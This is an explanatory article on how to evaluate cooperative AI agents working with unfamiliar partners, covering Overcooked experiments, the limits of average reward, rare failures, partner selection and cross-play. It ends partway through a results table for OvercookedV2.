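# Measuring how well cooperative AI agents work with new partners: the limits of average reward and the alternatives

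## Cooperative agents, unfamiliar partners and average reward

A cooperative AI agent works towards a goal that it shares with at least one other player, who may be a person or another program. Researchers mostly study such agents in games with a shared reward, where every player receives the same points and nobody can gain by making a partner worse off. An agent usually learns the game by playing it repeatedly with a small set of partners, and then has to play with somebody else. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied the strict form of this problem, called zero-shot coordination, in which the agent must cooperate with a new partner without further training or prior agreement. One of their motivating examples was self-driving cars from different firms, which have to deal with each other in traffic every day. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced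 AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, along with conflict and collusion, as a way groups of AI systems can fail.

Unfamiliar players are less of a problem in competitive games because the agent benefits from an opponent's mistakes, whereas a partner's mistakes hurt both players, especially if the agent did not allow for them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive version, the agent plans for the strongest possible opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the shared-reward version, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, but the human takes the wrong branch and both players get 1, the worst possible result.

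Before releasing an agent, an evaluator would like to know how well it will work with unfamiliar partners. Most papers report its average reward. The meaning of that number depends heavily on who the partners were, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish between kinds of partners.

### The Overcooked test

Much of the evidence comes from a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. They simplified the video game *Overcooked* because they wanted a task in which coordination was hard. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area, then start again. Both cooks receive 20 points for each delivery. At every step, each cook chooses one of six actions: move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the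 tile in front of the cook (placing an onion on a counter, for instance). Carroll and colleagues counted the points over 400 steps. Later versions replace onions with tomatoes or change the length of the game, but the task is the same.

The floor plans make coordination difficult. In the layout called Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around it. Coordination can fail even in situations that look easy. Suppose one pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. The layout makes it quicker for the human to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the human goes for a dish. An agent that assumes its partner always plays optimally will keep walking towards the dishes too, and nobody fetches the onion.

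Overcooked has limits as a test. Both cooks see the entire kitchen, so they may never need to communicate. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced most failures with new partners in the original game to situations the agents had never practised. They built a successor, *OvercookedV2*, in which the cooks see less and some information is hidden from them.

### Policies, best responses and conventions

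An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed so far. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected in it, so two cooks who deliver seven soups have a return of 140. Many papers discount later rewards slightly, but this doesn't affect the argument. The ego agent is the agent under evaluation, and the partner population is the set of partner policies that a developer uses to train or test it.

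Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment from the ego agent's point of view. For any such partner, there is therefore a policy that earns the highest expected return, called the best response to that partner. The best response may differ from one partner to another.

An agent's score changes most sharply from one partner to another when players rely on conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game that shows how conventions can clash. A sender sees a random number from 1 to 4 and picks one of the letters A to D. A guesser sees the letter and either names a number, for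 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, or bails out for 0 points. The pair plays 16 rounds, and the guesser learns the true number after each one. One pair might settle on A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4, while another uses the same code with B and C swapped. Each pair scores a perfect 16. If the first pair's guesser plays with the second pair's sender, it gets every 1 and 4 right and every 2 and 3 wrong, for an expected return of zero, the same as bailing out every round. This happens even though the two codes are equally good and both players are skilled.

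A best response can also be defined for a whole population, as the policy with the highest average return across its members. In the letter game, suppose half the senders use each code. The best guesser has even odds of getting the first B or C right, then sees the true number and knows the code from then on. It loses about one point to the uncertainty and averages roughly 15 with either sender, while a specialist would get 16 with one and nothing with the other. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, describe this as the loss from adapting to a partner during play. Training may not find such an adaptive policy. Ni and colleagues found that as they added senders to the training pool, a single agent trained with all of them tended to settle into one static, passable way of playing.

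### One formula, three distributions

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, write the goal of working with unknown partners as an expected return. In slightly simplified notation, the average reward of an ego policy $\pi^{\text{ego}}$ is

$$
J(\pi^{\text{ego}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D,\; s_0 \sim p_0}\left[\, V(s_0 \mid \pi, \pi^{\text{ego}}) \,\right].
$$

Here $D$ is a probability distribution over partners, $p_0$ is a distribution over starting states, and $V$ is the two policies' expected return from a given starting state. To estimate $J$, one samples a partner and a starting state, plays an episode, records the return, and averages the returns over repeated episodes.

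Training reward, validation reward and deployment reward all come from this formula. For training reward, $D$ covers the partners that the agent learns with, typically each equally often. For validation reward, $D$ covers a fixed set of partners that the developer kept out of training. Knott and colleagues used 20 of these, ten that imitated recorded human play and ten built around an explicit planning procedure. For deployment reward, $D$ covers whoever the agent ends up working with, and the starting states include any objects those people leave on the counters. Developers don't have that distribution in advance. Knott and colleagues add that releasing the agent changes the distribution, because people alter their behaviour once they can work with the agent.

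In the letter game, the reward of the guesser from the first pair depends heavily on $D$, even though its policy stays the same. Its training reward is 16. If the validation set contains equal numbers of senders using each code, its validation reward is 8. If every partner it meets after release uses the swapped code, its deployment reward is 0.

In practice, the estimate is based on rather few partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) pairs each agent with twelve held-out partners and plays five episodes from each of the two starting positions, for a total of 120 episodes. Each partner therefore counts for a twelfth of the average, regardless of how many real partners would behave like it. More episodes with the same partners would reduce the random error but wouldn't change these weights.

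There is no agreed way to choose how much weight each partner gets in the average. Wang and colleagues count only competent partners, meaning those who reach some minimum return with their own best response. That seems fair, since an agent shouldn't be faulted for failing with a partner nobody could succeed with. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, object that most methods assume a specific distribution over partners, and they train their agent against an adversarially chosen distribution instead. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, argue that even varied, held-out validation partners may not resemble the ones an agent will meet in the world. For the card game Hanabi, they tested instead with bots trained on human games and a bot that follows human players' conventions.

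### How developers train the agents

In self-play, an agent learns with copies of itself or with a partner that trains alongside it. The two adjust to each other until they share a convention, and the reward does not discourage arbitrary ones. Carroll and colleagues saw this in an Overcooked layout called Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter. For any given part of the task, their self-play agents usually expected traffic to run only clockwise or only anticlockwise. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

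Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning on records of people playing to train a model to predict the action that the human took in each situation. The developer can then use the model as a stand-in for a person. Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 human games per layout, split them in two, and trained one model on each half. One model served as a training partner for their agent, and the other stood in for the human at test time. Cloned models are cheap substitutes for people, but they don't always play well in situations outside the recordings. Some of the models in this study got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a model act at random after three steps in the same place. Because cloned models often serve as validation partners, their odd behaviour can affect the score.

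A third approach trains the agent with a population of partners. The standard example is fictitious co-play, from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, differing only in the random seed that set their initial networks. They saved three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that had reached half of its eventual reward, and the finished one. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection. The separate seeds were meant to supply different conventions, such as which side to take when two cooks meet head on, and the saved versions were meant to supply different levels of skill. With a cloned human model as partner, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 without the earlier versions.

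In 2026, Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write the policy as a computer program. The model tests its program in self-play and revises it for up to two hours, aiming for a policy that will work with independently written partners. On OvercookedV2, the finished programs worked with programs from separate runs better than any earlier method in the comparison. Because the feedback during development came only from self-play, developers still need another test to learn how a program does with an unfamiliar partner.

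### Scoring an agent and describing its partners

Average reward, cross-play results and unit tests all score an ego agent, so the scores can change when that agent is replaced. Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately, and unit tests check the agent's behaviour in situations that a designer picked by hand.

Other measures describe a set of partners and can be computed before any ego agent is trained. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) introduced expected action variation, which is roughly the chance that two agents drawn from a population will act differently in the same state. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, uses both kinds of measure. It picks test partners by best-response diversity, which measures how much the best responses to those partners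 differ. It then scores the ego agent by best-response proximity, which compares the agent's return with that of an approximate best response to the same partner.

The two kinds are easy to confuse because papers report both to support claims about robustness, the ability to keep performing acceptably with partners and in situations absent from training. A high expected action variation in the training population means that the agent practised with partners who act differently from one another. How much the agent gained from that practice has to be measured on the agent itself. When McKee and colleagues did this across four games, more varied training partners were associated with better performance in some games but not in others.

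## How a high average reward can hide failures

Evaluators usually test a cooperative agent by averaging its reward over partners it has not met. An agent can do well on this test and still be useless to some of the people who will work with it. Part of the problem is that high rewards with some partners can offset low rewards with others, which would happen even if the test partners were a perfect sample of the real ones. The rest arises because the partners and situations in the test differ from those the agent meets later.

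### One bad partner in twenty

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents with the same 20 partners. Agent X earns 200 with 19 of them and 0 with the last, while Agent Y earns 180 with every partner. X ranks first because its average is 19 × 200 / 20 = 190 and Y's is 180. If each test partner represents a twentieth of future users, X will deliver more soup in total, but one user in twenty will get nothing from X. The average doesn't show this failure, because an agent that earned 190 with every partner would have the same score.

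X's lead also depends on what share of users play like the twentieth partner. If that share is $f$, X averages $200(1-f)$, which drops below Y's 180 once $f$ passes 10%. With three such users in twenty, X averages 170, so Y is better even by average reward.

Statistics that resist outliers make this worse. X's median score and interquartile mean are both 200. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *ZSC-Eval* uses it to combine scores across partners for statistical reliability, so an agent could fail with up to a quarter of the partners without affecting the combined score.

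Trained agents can also earn a high average reward while failing with some partners. Villin and colleagues tested several in a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. One agent had trained with earlier versions of itself, and another had trained as a best response to a population of ten policies. Paired with ten unfamiliar partners and with copies of themselves, they averaged rewards of 152.2 and 151.4, or between seven and eight soups. In their worst pairings they earned 16.7 and 33.6, or less than one soup and less than two. Each method had only three training runs, too few to be confident that the second agent is better in the worst case.

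*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with language-model agents. An agent that always fails on particular tasks has the same mean success rate as one that fails equally often at random. The difference matters to users because they can learn to avoid predictable failures. Agent X would be much less of a problem if its developer knew which people it fails with and could warn them. Rabanser and colleagues add that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as deleting somebody's files.

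### Failures too rare to turn up in a test

Some failures depend on a rare coincidence and could happen with any partner. Suppose an agent earns 200 in a normal episode but gets stuck and earns 0 in 1 of every 1,000. The chance that a 100-episode test contains no such failure is

$$
0.999^{100} \approx 0.905,
$$

so about 90% of such tests would miss it. A test of 1,000 episodes would still miss it 37% of the time, and an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs about 3,000. After release, a million episodes would bring about a thousand failures. Even a test that does catch one may not alert anybody. A single 0 among ninety-nine scores of 200 brings the average down to 198, which looks like ordinary noise.

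Giving serious failures a large negative reward doesn't fix this, because it lowers the average only in tests where a failure occurs. If the rare failure has a reward of −200,000, the agent's true expected return is slightly below zero, and nobody should release it. But 90% of the 100-episode tests would still give an average of 200. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about self-driving cars. If a company decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, it would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth releasing. In general, being confident that a failure rate is below $\varepsilon$ requires at least $1/\varepsilon$ episodes of random testing.

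Uesato and colleagues then measured how long random testing takes to find a failure in trained agents. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from various starting poses. Across five agents, the median number of random episodes before a fall was 110,000. In a simulated driving task, finding a crash took a median of 1,000 episodes. They found failures much faster by training a model on the failures of earlier, clumsier versions of the agent and using it to pick difficult starting conditions. For the humanoid, this reduced the median to 33 episodes.

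These agents acted alone, and the method is harder to apply to cooperation. Knott and colleagues point out that an unrestricted search for difficult partners in Overcooked could end up selecting one who stands in front of the serving area all game. No agent can score with such a partner, so testers would learn nothing about the agent from its failure.

When failures depend on the type of partner, as they do for agent X, running more episodes with the same partners won't reveal failures with types missing from the sample. If one person in twenty has the habit that defeats the agent, a random sample of twelve partners will include nobody with that habit 54% of the time ($0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$), whether the evaluator runs 120 episodes or 12,000. A 95% chance of including at least one such person requires 59 partners. Knott and colleagues tried testing with real people in early experiments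 and found that people's play varied so much that learning anything about robustness would have required huge samples.

### New kitchens

The tests so far have fairly represented the conditions agents will face. An experiment by McKee and colleagues shows how far an average can mislead when a test doesn't. They wrote a program that generates random kitchens with different sizes, counters and pot positions. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these kitchens until the reward stopped rising, then tested them on 100 kitchens no agent had seen. They repeated the experiment ten times. The average rewards were as follows, with standard deviations across the ten runs in brackets.

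| Kitchens in training | Reward in training kitchens | Reward in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359.7 (103.3) | 0.4 (0.3) |
| 10 | 345.5 (36.7) | 2.8 (1.4) |
| 100 | 351.8 (24.4) | 103.0 (16.3) |
| 1,000 | 296.6 (23.3) | 244.6 (20.8) |
| 10,000 | 284.4 (13.4) | 274.0 (15.4) |

In this version an agent also earned 1 point for each tomato it put in a pot, so an average of 0.4 is less than the reward for a single tomato. An evaluator with only the training scores would have picked the agents that did best in training, but these had learned to cook in one particular room and failed in any other.

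The training scores are not strictly comparable with each other, since one kitchen may be easier than a mixture of 10,000. This probably explains much of the wide spread in the first row, where each run used a different single kitchen. The 75-point gap between the first and last rows is smaller than that spread. The scores in new kitchens don't have this problem. The same pattern appeared in a traffic game, where agents had to reach their destinations without colliding. Agents trained on one level scored 65.5 on that level and 6.3 on new levels, while agents trained on 10,000 levels scored 59.0 on those levels and 58.9 on new ones.

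This experiment tested agents only on new levels. Each agent trained in a population of one, so its partner was a copy of itself in both training and the test. The agents failed in new kitchens even though their partners shared all their conventions. This result bears on cooperation indirectly, because partners change the state of the kitchen, for instance by leaving dishes on the counters, and an agent that saw little variety in training may not cope with those changes.

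### New partners

More recently, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, compared how well agents play with new partners. They had a language model describe different ways of playing a game and then write each one as a program. They trained an agent with four of these programs as partners and compared it with agents trained by older methods. Each agent then played with four held-out partners, which the researchers had scripted by hand. Unusually, *POPGEN* reports the reward with training partners as well as with held-out ones.

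Among the older methods, the "self-play" agent trained with four frozen partners, each from a separate self-play run, rather than with copies of itself. The fictitious co-play agent trained with twelve partners, three versions from each of four such runs. A third method, CoMeDi, builds its partners one at a time and rewards each new one for scoring badly with the partners already in the set. The table gives the averages in Overcooked, with standard deviations over five runs.

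| Method | Reward with training partners | Reward with held-out partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play partners | 133.8 (151.4) | 63.4 (65.4) |
| Fictitious co-play | 157.3 (134.2) | 40.5 (52.2) |
| CoMeDi | 313.0 (75.0) | 86.3 (31.5) |
| PopGen | 211.7 (122.1) | 120.9 (59.3) |

Fictitious co-play scored higher than self-play with training partners and lower with held-out ones. If both differences are real, a developer who chose between them by training reward would choose the wrong one. The results illustrate such a reversal but don't establish it, because scores varied widely across runs. For self-play with training partners, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. If the runs are treated as independent, the 23.5-point difference with training partners has a standard error of about 90, and the 22.9-point difference with held-out partners has one of about 37, so either could easily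 be chance. The training scores also don't come from a common test, since each agent was scored with its own set of partners.

CoMeDi and PopGen also swap places between the columns. They differ by 101 points in one column, with a standard error of about 64, and by 35 points in the other, with a standard error of about 30. These differences are more suggestive, but both are still less than the two standard errors that researchers commonly require.

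CoMeDi's drop from 313.0 to 86.3 is too large to attribute to chance, but we can't attribute all of it to unfamiliarity. Each held-out cook does only part of the job, which may make them harder for any agent to work with. Across the study's five methods and four games, agents scored higher with held-out partners than with their training partners in 7 of the 20 combinations. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects how capable the partners are as well as how well the agent works with unfamiliar ones.

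Villin and colleagues found a cleaner reversal in a much smaller game, three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 4 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each agent trained with nine fixed policies and a copy of itself. The researchers compared a best response to an equal mixture of these partners with an agent trained for the worst possible mixture. With the training partners, the best response averaged 8.54 and the other agent 7.69. With 512 new partners, each fairly close in behaviour to one of the nine fixed policies, the best response averaged 8.07 and the other agent 8.34. The game is small enough that the researchers could calculate these expected returns exactly, so the reversal isn't due to chance in individual episodes. The game isn't fully cooperative, since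 one player can gain at the other's expense, but the result shows that the ranking by average reward can reverse when the partners change only moderately.

### Easy partners

The held-out averages in Overcooked have another weakness, which appears once one looks at the four partners separately. One of them loads onions and starts the pot but never serves. Another only loads onions. The remaining two only serve, one of them waiting by the pot until the soup is ready. Teiletche and colleagues report these average rewards:

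| Method | Loads and starts | Only loads | Fetches a dish and serves | Waits and serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play partners | 242 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 150 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| CoMeDi | 81 | 11 | 141 | 112 |
| PopGen | 341 | 36 | 53 | 53 |

The self-play method earned about 95% of its total with the first partner and nothing with two of the others. It beat fictitious co-play on the held-out test only because it scored higher with that first partner, since the two methods scored the same with the other three.

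Most of the self-play policies that the agent trained with spent their time fetching onions and putting them in pots, so it had little reason to learn to do this itself. As a result, it put no onions in any pot with any of the four held-out partners. This didn't matter with a partner who did all the cooking, but partners who only served never had anything to serve. With the partner who filled the pot but didn't start it, the agent picked up a dish about 22 times per episode and never got any soup to put in it.

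The choice of partners can determine which method scores highest. In Overcooked, PopGen averages 120.9 and CoMeDi 86.3 over all four partners. Without the partner that loads and starts the pot, PopGen averages about 47 and CoMeDi about 88. Neither set of partners is the correct one, because nobody knows how many real users would behave like each script. Although PopGen's first place in Overcooked depends on one easy partner, its overall success doesn't, because it had the highest score with 14 of the 16 held-out partners across all four games.

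An easy partner can also raise every agent's score without helping to tell the agents apart. In another of the four games, two players get 2 points if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. One held-out partner heads for whichever landmark is closest to its teammate, and all five methods scored between 1.93 and 2.00 with it. This adds about half a point to each method's average over four partners, however badly the agent does with the rest. Scores differed more with a partner that approaches its teammate and then sets off for a distant landmark. The PopGen agent averaged 1.60 with that partner, and the self-play agent averaged 0.40.

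*ZSC-Eval* similarly criticizes mean returns because they don't account for how capable each partner is. A return of 100 may be excellent with a slow partner and poor with a fast one. Averaging the two also gives the fast partner more influence on the result, because rewards can differ more with that partner.

### People change after release

Even if an evaluator had a perfect sample of today's users and every situation they produce, the average reward could still be wrong after release because, as Knott and colleagues point out, people change their behavior in response to the agent.

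The letter game from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. A guesser whose code clashes with every sender's earns 0 at first. If the senders work out its code and adopt it, the guesser earns a perfect 16 without any change to its policy. People adapted similarly to Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents, giving way after repeated collisions. If an agent's average reward rises after some weeks, its users may therefore have learned to work around it.

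Adaptation could also lower the reward. A cook who sees that the agent nearly always serves the soup might stop checking the pots. During the test, that person would have noticed a forgotten soup and served it, but after release the soup would go unserved. A short trial can't reveal this if people haven't had time to form the habit.

Knott and colleagues note that even a study with real people would miss many unusual situations that a large user base will eventually produce, so they wrote tests for such situations by hand. When they changed the training method, the test results and the average reward sometimes moved in opposite directions.

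### Why average reward is still needed

The average reward is still worth reporting, because an agent can be consistent without being useful. An agent that stands still earns 0 in every kitchen and with every partner, familiar or new, so it gets a perfect score on any measure of consistency.

The reliability measures from Rabanser and colleagues can give a high score to an agent that rarely or never succeeds. For outcome consistency, they run each task several times and record the share of successes, $p$. The score for the task works out to $1 - 4p(1-p)$, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task gets 0, while an agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both get 1. Their robustness scores divide the success rate under some disturbance by the normal success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 2% of tasks in both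 conditions also gets the top score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues chose these formulas to measure reliability separately from ability, so anyone who uses them still has to report ability as well.

There is also a case in which the average is exactly the right thing to maximise. Wang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the partners and how often each will appear. Define the agent's regret with a partner as the best return anyone could get with that partner, $V^*(\pi)$, minus the return the agent gets. The average regret is then

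$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D}\left[V^*(\pi)\right] - J(\pi^{\text{ego}}).
$$

An agent's regret with a partner is the best reward achievable with that partner minus the reward the agent gets. The best achievable reward doesn't depend on the agent, so the agent with the highest average reward also has the lowest average regret. This argument fails when the evaluator doesn't know $D$, the distribution of partners, as is normally the case with new partners. For that case, Wang and colleagues train agents to minimize the largest regret that any competent partner could cause.

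Looking only at the worst case also has problems. Villin and colleagues explain that if the worst partner makes success impossible, every agent gets the same worst-case score, so the score can't distinguish between them. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the agent trained for the worst-case return spent its training with a partner who always defected, so it never learned how to respond to one who cooperated. When such an agent meets a copy of itself and both defect in all three rounds, each gets 3 points instead of the 12 that cooperation would bring. This loss of 9 points is the largest in any of its training pairings, compared with a largest loss of about 5 for the best response to the equal mixture.

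Average reward with familiar partners is also an easy way to check whether an agent can do the task at all. Chirra and colleagues used it this way when they had language models write cooperative policies. Their instructions call the self-play return a "useful competence diagnostic" but not the goal.

How much weight to give the average against the worst case depends on the job. If agents X and Y only make soup, and a bad game loses nothing but the soup, X's extra ten points may be worth having. Y would be the obvious choice for a job like surgery, which Villin and colleagues give as an example where the result must not fall below a certain level with any partner.

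## Cross-play: pairing agents that were trained separately

In cross-play, an evaluator reruns an agent's training program with a different random seed, pairs the resulting agent with the original, and measures how well they do together. The second agent has learned the same task but has never trained with the first. This is the cheapest way to get new partners for testing. People are slow and expensive to recruit, and scripted partners only do what their author thought of.

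### Filling in the matrix

Suppose the evaluator trains ten agents for a two-player game, changing only the seed. Each run produces a player for both positions. The evaluator combines every first player with every second player, plays a few hundred episodes with each combination, and enters the average returns in a ten-by-ten matrix. Let $M_{ij}$ be the entry for the first player from run $i$ and the second player from run $j$. With $n$ runs, the self-play score, the cross-play score and the gap between them are

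$$
\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} M_{ii}, \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{gap} = \text{SP} - \text{XP}.
$$

The self-play score comes from the diagonal of the matrix and the cross-play score from the other 90 entries.

The letter game shows what this comparison can detect. Suppose each training run settles at random on one of the 24 ways to match four letters with four numbers. Players from the same run score a perfect 16. Two codes from different runs agree on one letter out of four on average, so a guesser that sticks to its own code is right a quarter of the time. Its expected return is −8, a failure the developer could not have detected from the self-play scores.

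Trained agents can fail almost as badly. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and try to cover four goals. The team gets 10 points for each step on which it covers all four and 1 point for each step on which it covers one. The agents can again divide the goals in 24 ways. Agents trained in self-play averaged 990 points with their own teammates and 77 with teammates from other runs. A team would earn more than 77 by keeping one agent on a goal for the whole episode.

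Extra episodes make each entry more precise but add no new partners. All 90 cross-play entries come from the same ten runs, and one unusual run affects 18 of them.

### Whose agents to pair

Most studies pair agents from repeated runs of a single algorithm, which Chirra and colleagues call inter-seed cross-play. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for working with new partners. If a method's agents can't work with each other, they are unlikely to work with outsiders, but agents that do work with each other may still fail with outsiders.

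Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs an agent from one training algorithm with an agent from another. Ni and colleagues credit this version to Lucas and Allen's 2022 paper, *Any-Play*. Lucas and Allen also proposed a one-sided score, which uses only partners from algorithms that do nothing to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, so any accommodation has to come from the agent under test.

Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, compared inter-seed cross-play with the one-sided score in Hanabi. In this card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, and have to help each other play cards in the right order with a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. For the one-sided score, they used 40 partners from four self-play algorithms. Some of the average scores in the two-player game were:

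| Training method | With other runs of the same method | With 40 outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Other-play uses the symmetries of a game to discourage arbitrary conventions. The last two methods train an agent with a varied population of partners. Hui and colleagues developed one of them, ScaPT, and its small lead over the maximum-entropy method is well within the margin of error.

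Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had played at random, which leads separate training runs to produce agents that play in compatible ways. These agents play almost perfectly with one another but do worse with outsiders than ordinary self-play agents do. Hui and colleagues conclude that the method "lacks genuine zero-shot coordination capability".

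That seems too strong, because the 40 outside agents all learned their conventions in self-play, so they aren't a neutral sample of strangers either. Chirra and colleagues tested other agents trained with off-belief learning and found that results depended heavily on the partner. The best of these agents did very well with agents from other runs (averaging 23.8), well with bots trained on human games (19.7), and very poorly with a bot that follows a written set of human conventions (5.2). The 19.7 was the highest score with the human-trained bots among the four older agents in that comparison.

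A more worrying result from Chirra and colleagues is that raising the inter-seed cross-play score did not clearly improve play with other kinds of partners. Strongly rewarding randomness in the agent's choices during training raised the inter-seed score of a standard reinforcement-learning method from 15.6 to 24.4. However, the average score with the human-trained bots fell from 13.6 to 11.6, and the score with the convention-following bot stayed at about 4.

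### Where the gap in Overcooked came from

Gessler and colleagues tested whether clashing conventions, like those in the letter game, explain poor cross-play in Overcooked. They trained ten agents in self-play on each of the five standard layouts and ran 500 episodes with every pairing. They then trained ten more agents per layout with a method they call state augmentation. The table gives the average scores.

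| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play, augmented | Cross-play, augmented | Gap, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

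In two layouts, agents did as well with new partners as with their own. Gessler and colleagues attribute this to those layouts having few good strategies, so a new partner rarely does anything surprising. In the other three layouts, ordinary self-play agents lost between 31% and 64% of their score with new partners.

State augmentation changes only the states in which episodes begin. The researchers let all the agents play with each other, saved every tenth state of the kitchen, and then trained each agent in self-play starting from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times during training, without increasing the total amount of practice. An agent might therefore begin an episode with onions and dishes in places where its own partner would never have left them. It still practised only with its own partner, so two separately trained agents had no chance to agree on a convention.

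This raised cross-play in Counter Circuit from 59 to 140 and closed most of the gap in Forced Coordination. None of the augmented pairings failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from unfamiliar states. An agent might follow much the same plan as its partner but move at a slightly different time or by a different path, which could put the partner in a situation it had never learned to handle.

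A toy problem called the Button Game illustrates the difference. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is on and guesses the animal, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. He doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers, because an even-numbered bulb always means a cat.

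Separately trained pairs did well in self-play and failed in cross-play. If Alice always presses button 3, Bob only sees bulbs 6 and 7, so he gets no training on what bulb 12 means. When the researchers trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he saw every bulb and got a perfect score with every Alice. The cross-play matrix for the self-play pairs looks just like one produced by clashing conventions, although the game doesn't require a convention.

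The evidence from Overcooked is harder to interpret than the evidence from the Button Game. The saved states came from the same group of agents that later served as test partners, so a partner from outside that group could still have led the augmented agents into new situations. Practising from a wider range of states may also have made the agents rely less on their conventions, in which case the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes.

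The remaining gap of 71 in Coordination Ring is particularly hard to interpret. Cross-play doubled from 96 to 198, but self-play also rose, from 214 to 269, because some of the augmented agents discovered a faster way of working that earned about 300. If self-play had stayed at 214, the gap would have been only 16. Some of the 71 points may reflect a real clash, such as the one between clockwise and anticlockwise traffic that Carroll and colleagues saw in this layout, and some may just reflect fast agents working with slower ones.

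The size of the gap also depends on the training setup. Kang and colleagues trained self-play agents with the same basic learning algorithm and simulation library as Gessler and colleagues, but with a different network design. The self-play scores in the two studies were almost identical in two of the layouts, at 253 and 259 in Cramped Room and 200 and 199 in Forced Coordination. In cross-play, Kang and colleagues' agents scored 187 in Cramped Room, compared with 257 for Gessler and colleagues' agents, and 10 in Forced Coordination, compared with 138. The near-zero gap that Gessler and colleagues found in Cramped Room is therefore not a property of the kitchen itself.

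### Games that need a convention

In some games, practice with unfamiliar states does not help. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Cat and Dog. Alice again sees an animal, but now her only signal is a single light, which she can leave off or turn on. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and either player can quit for a point or less.

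A pair that trains together can agree that "on" means cat, or that it means dog, and score 10 every time. If separate pairs choose between these codes at random, half of the cross-play pairings score 10 and the other half −10, for an average of zero. Bob has seen the light on and off many times, but he can't know what a new Alice means by it. The safe choice is to remove the wall, which earns 5 with any sensible partner, half of what a pair can score in self-play by using a code.

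Gessler and colleagues built *OvercookedV2* around problems like this. In its Grounded Coordination layouts, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button to reveal it to the other, but doing so incurs a penalty. The Test-Time layouts have no such button, but both cooks can tell when a delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they play. In Demo Cook, one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot. A wrong delivery loses 20 points, so scores can be negative. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for three of the six layouts.

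| Training method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Ring | Test-Time Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 164 / −12 | 145 / −81 |
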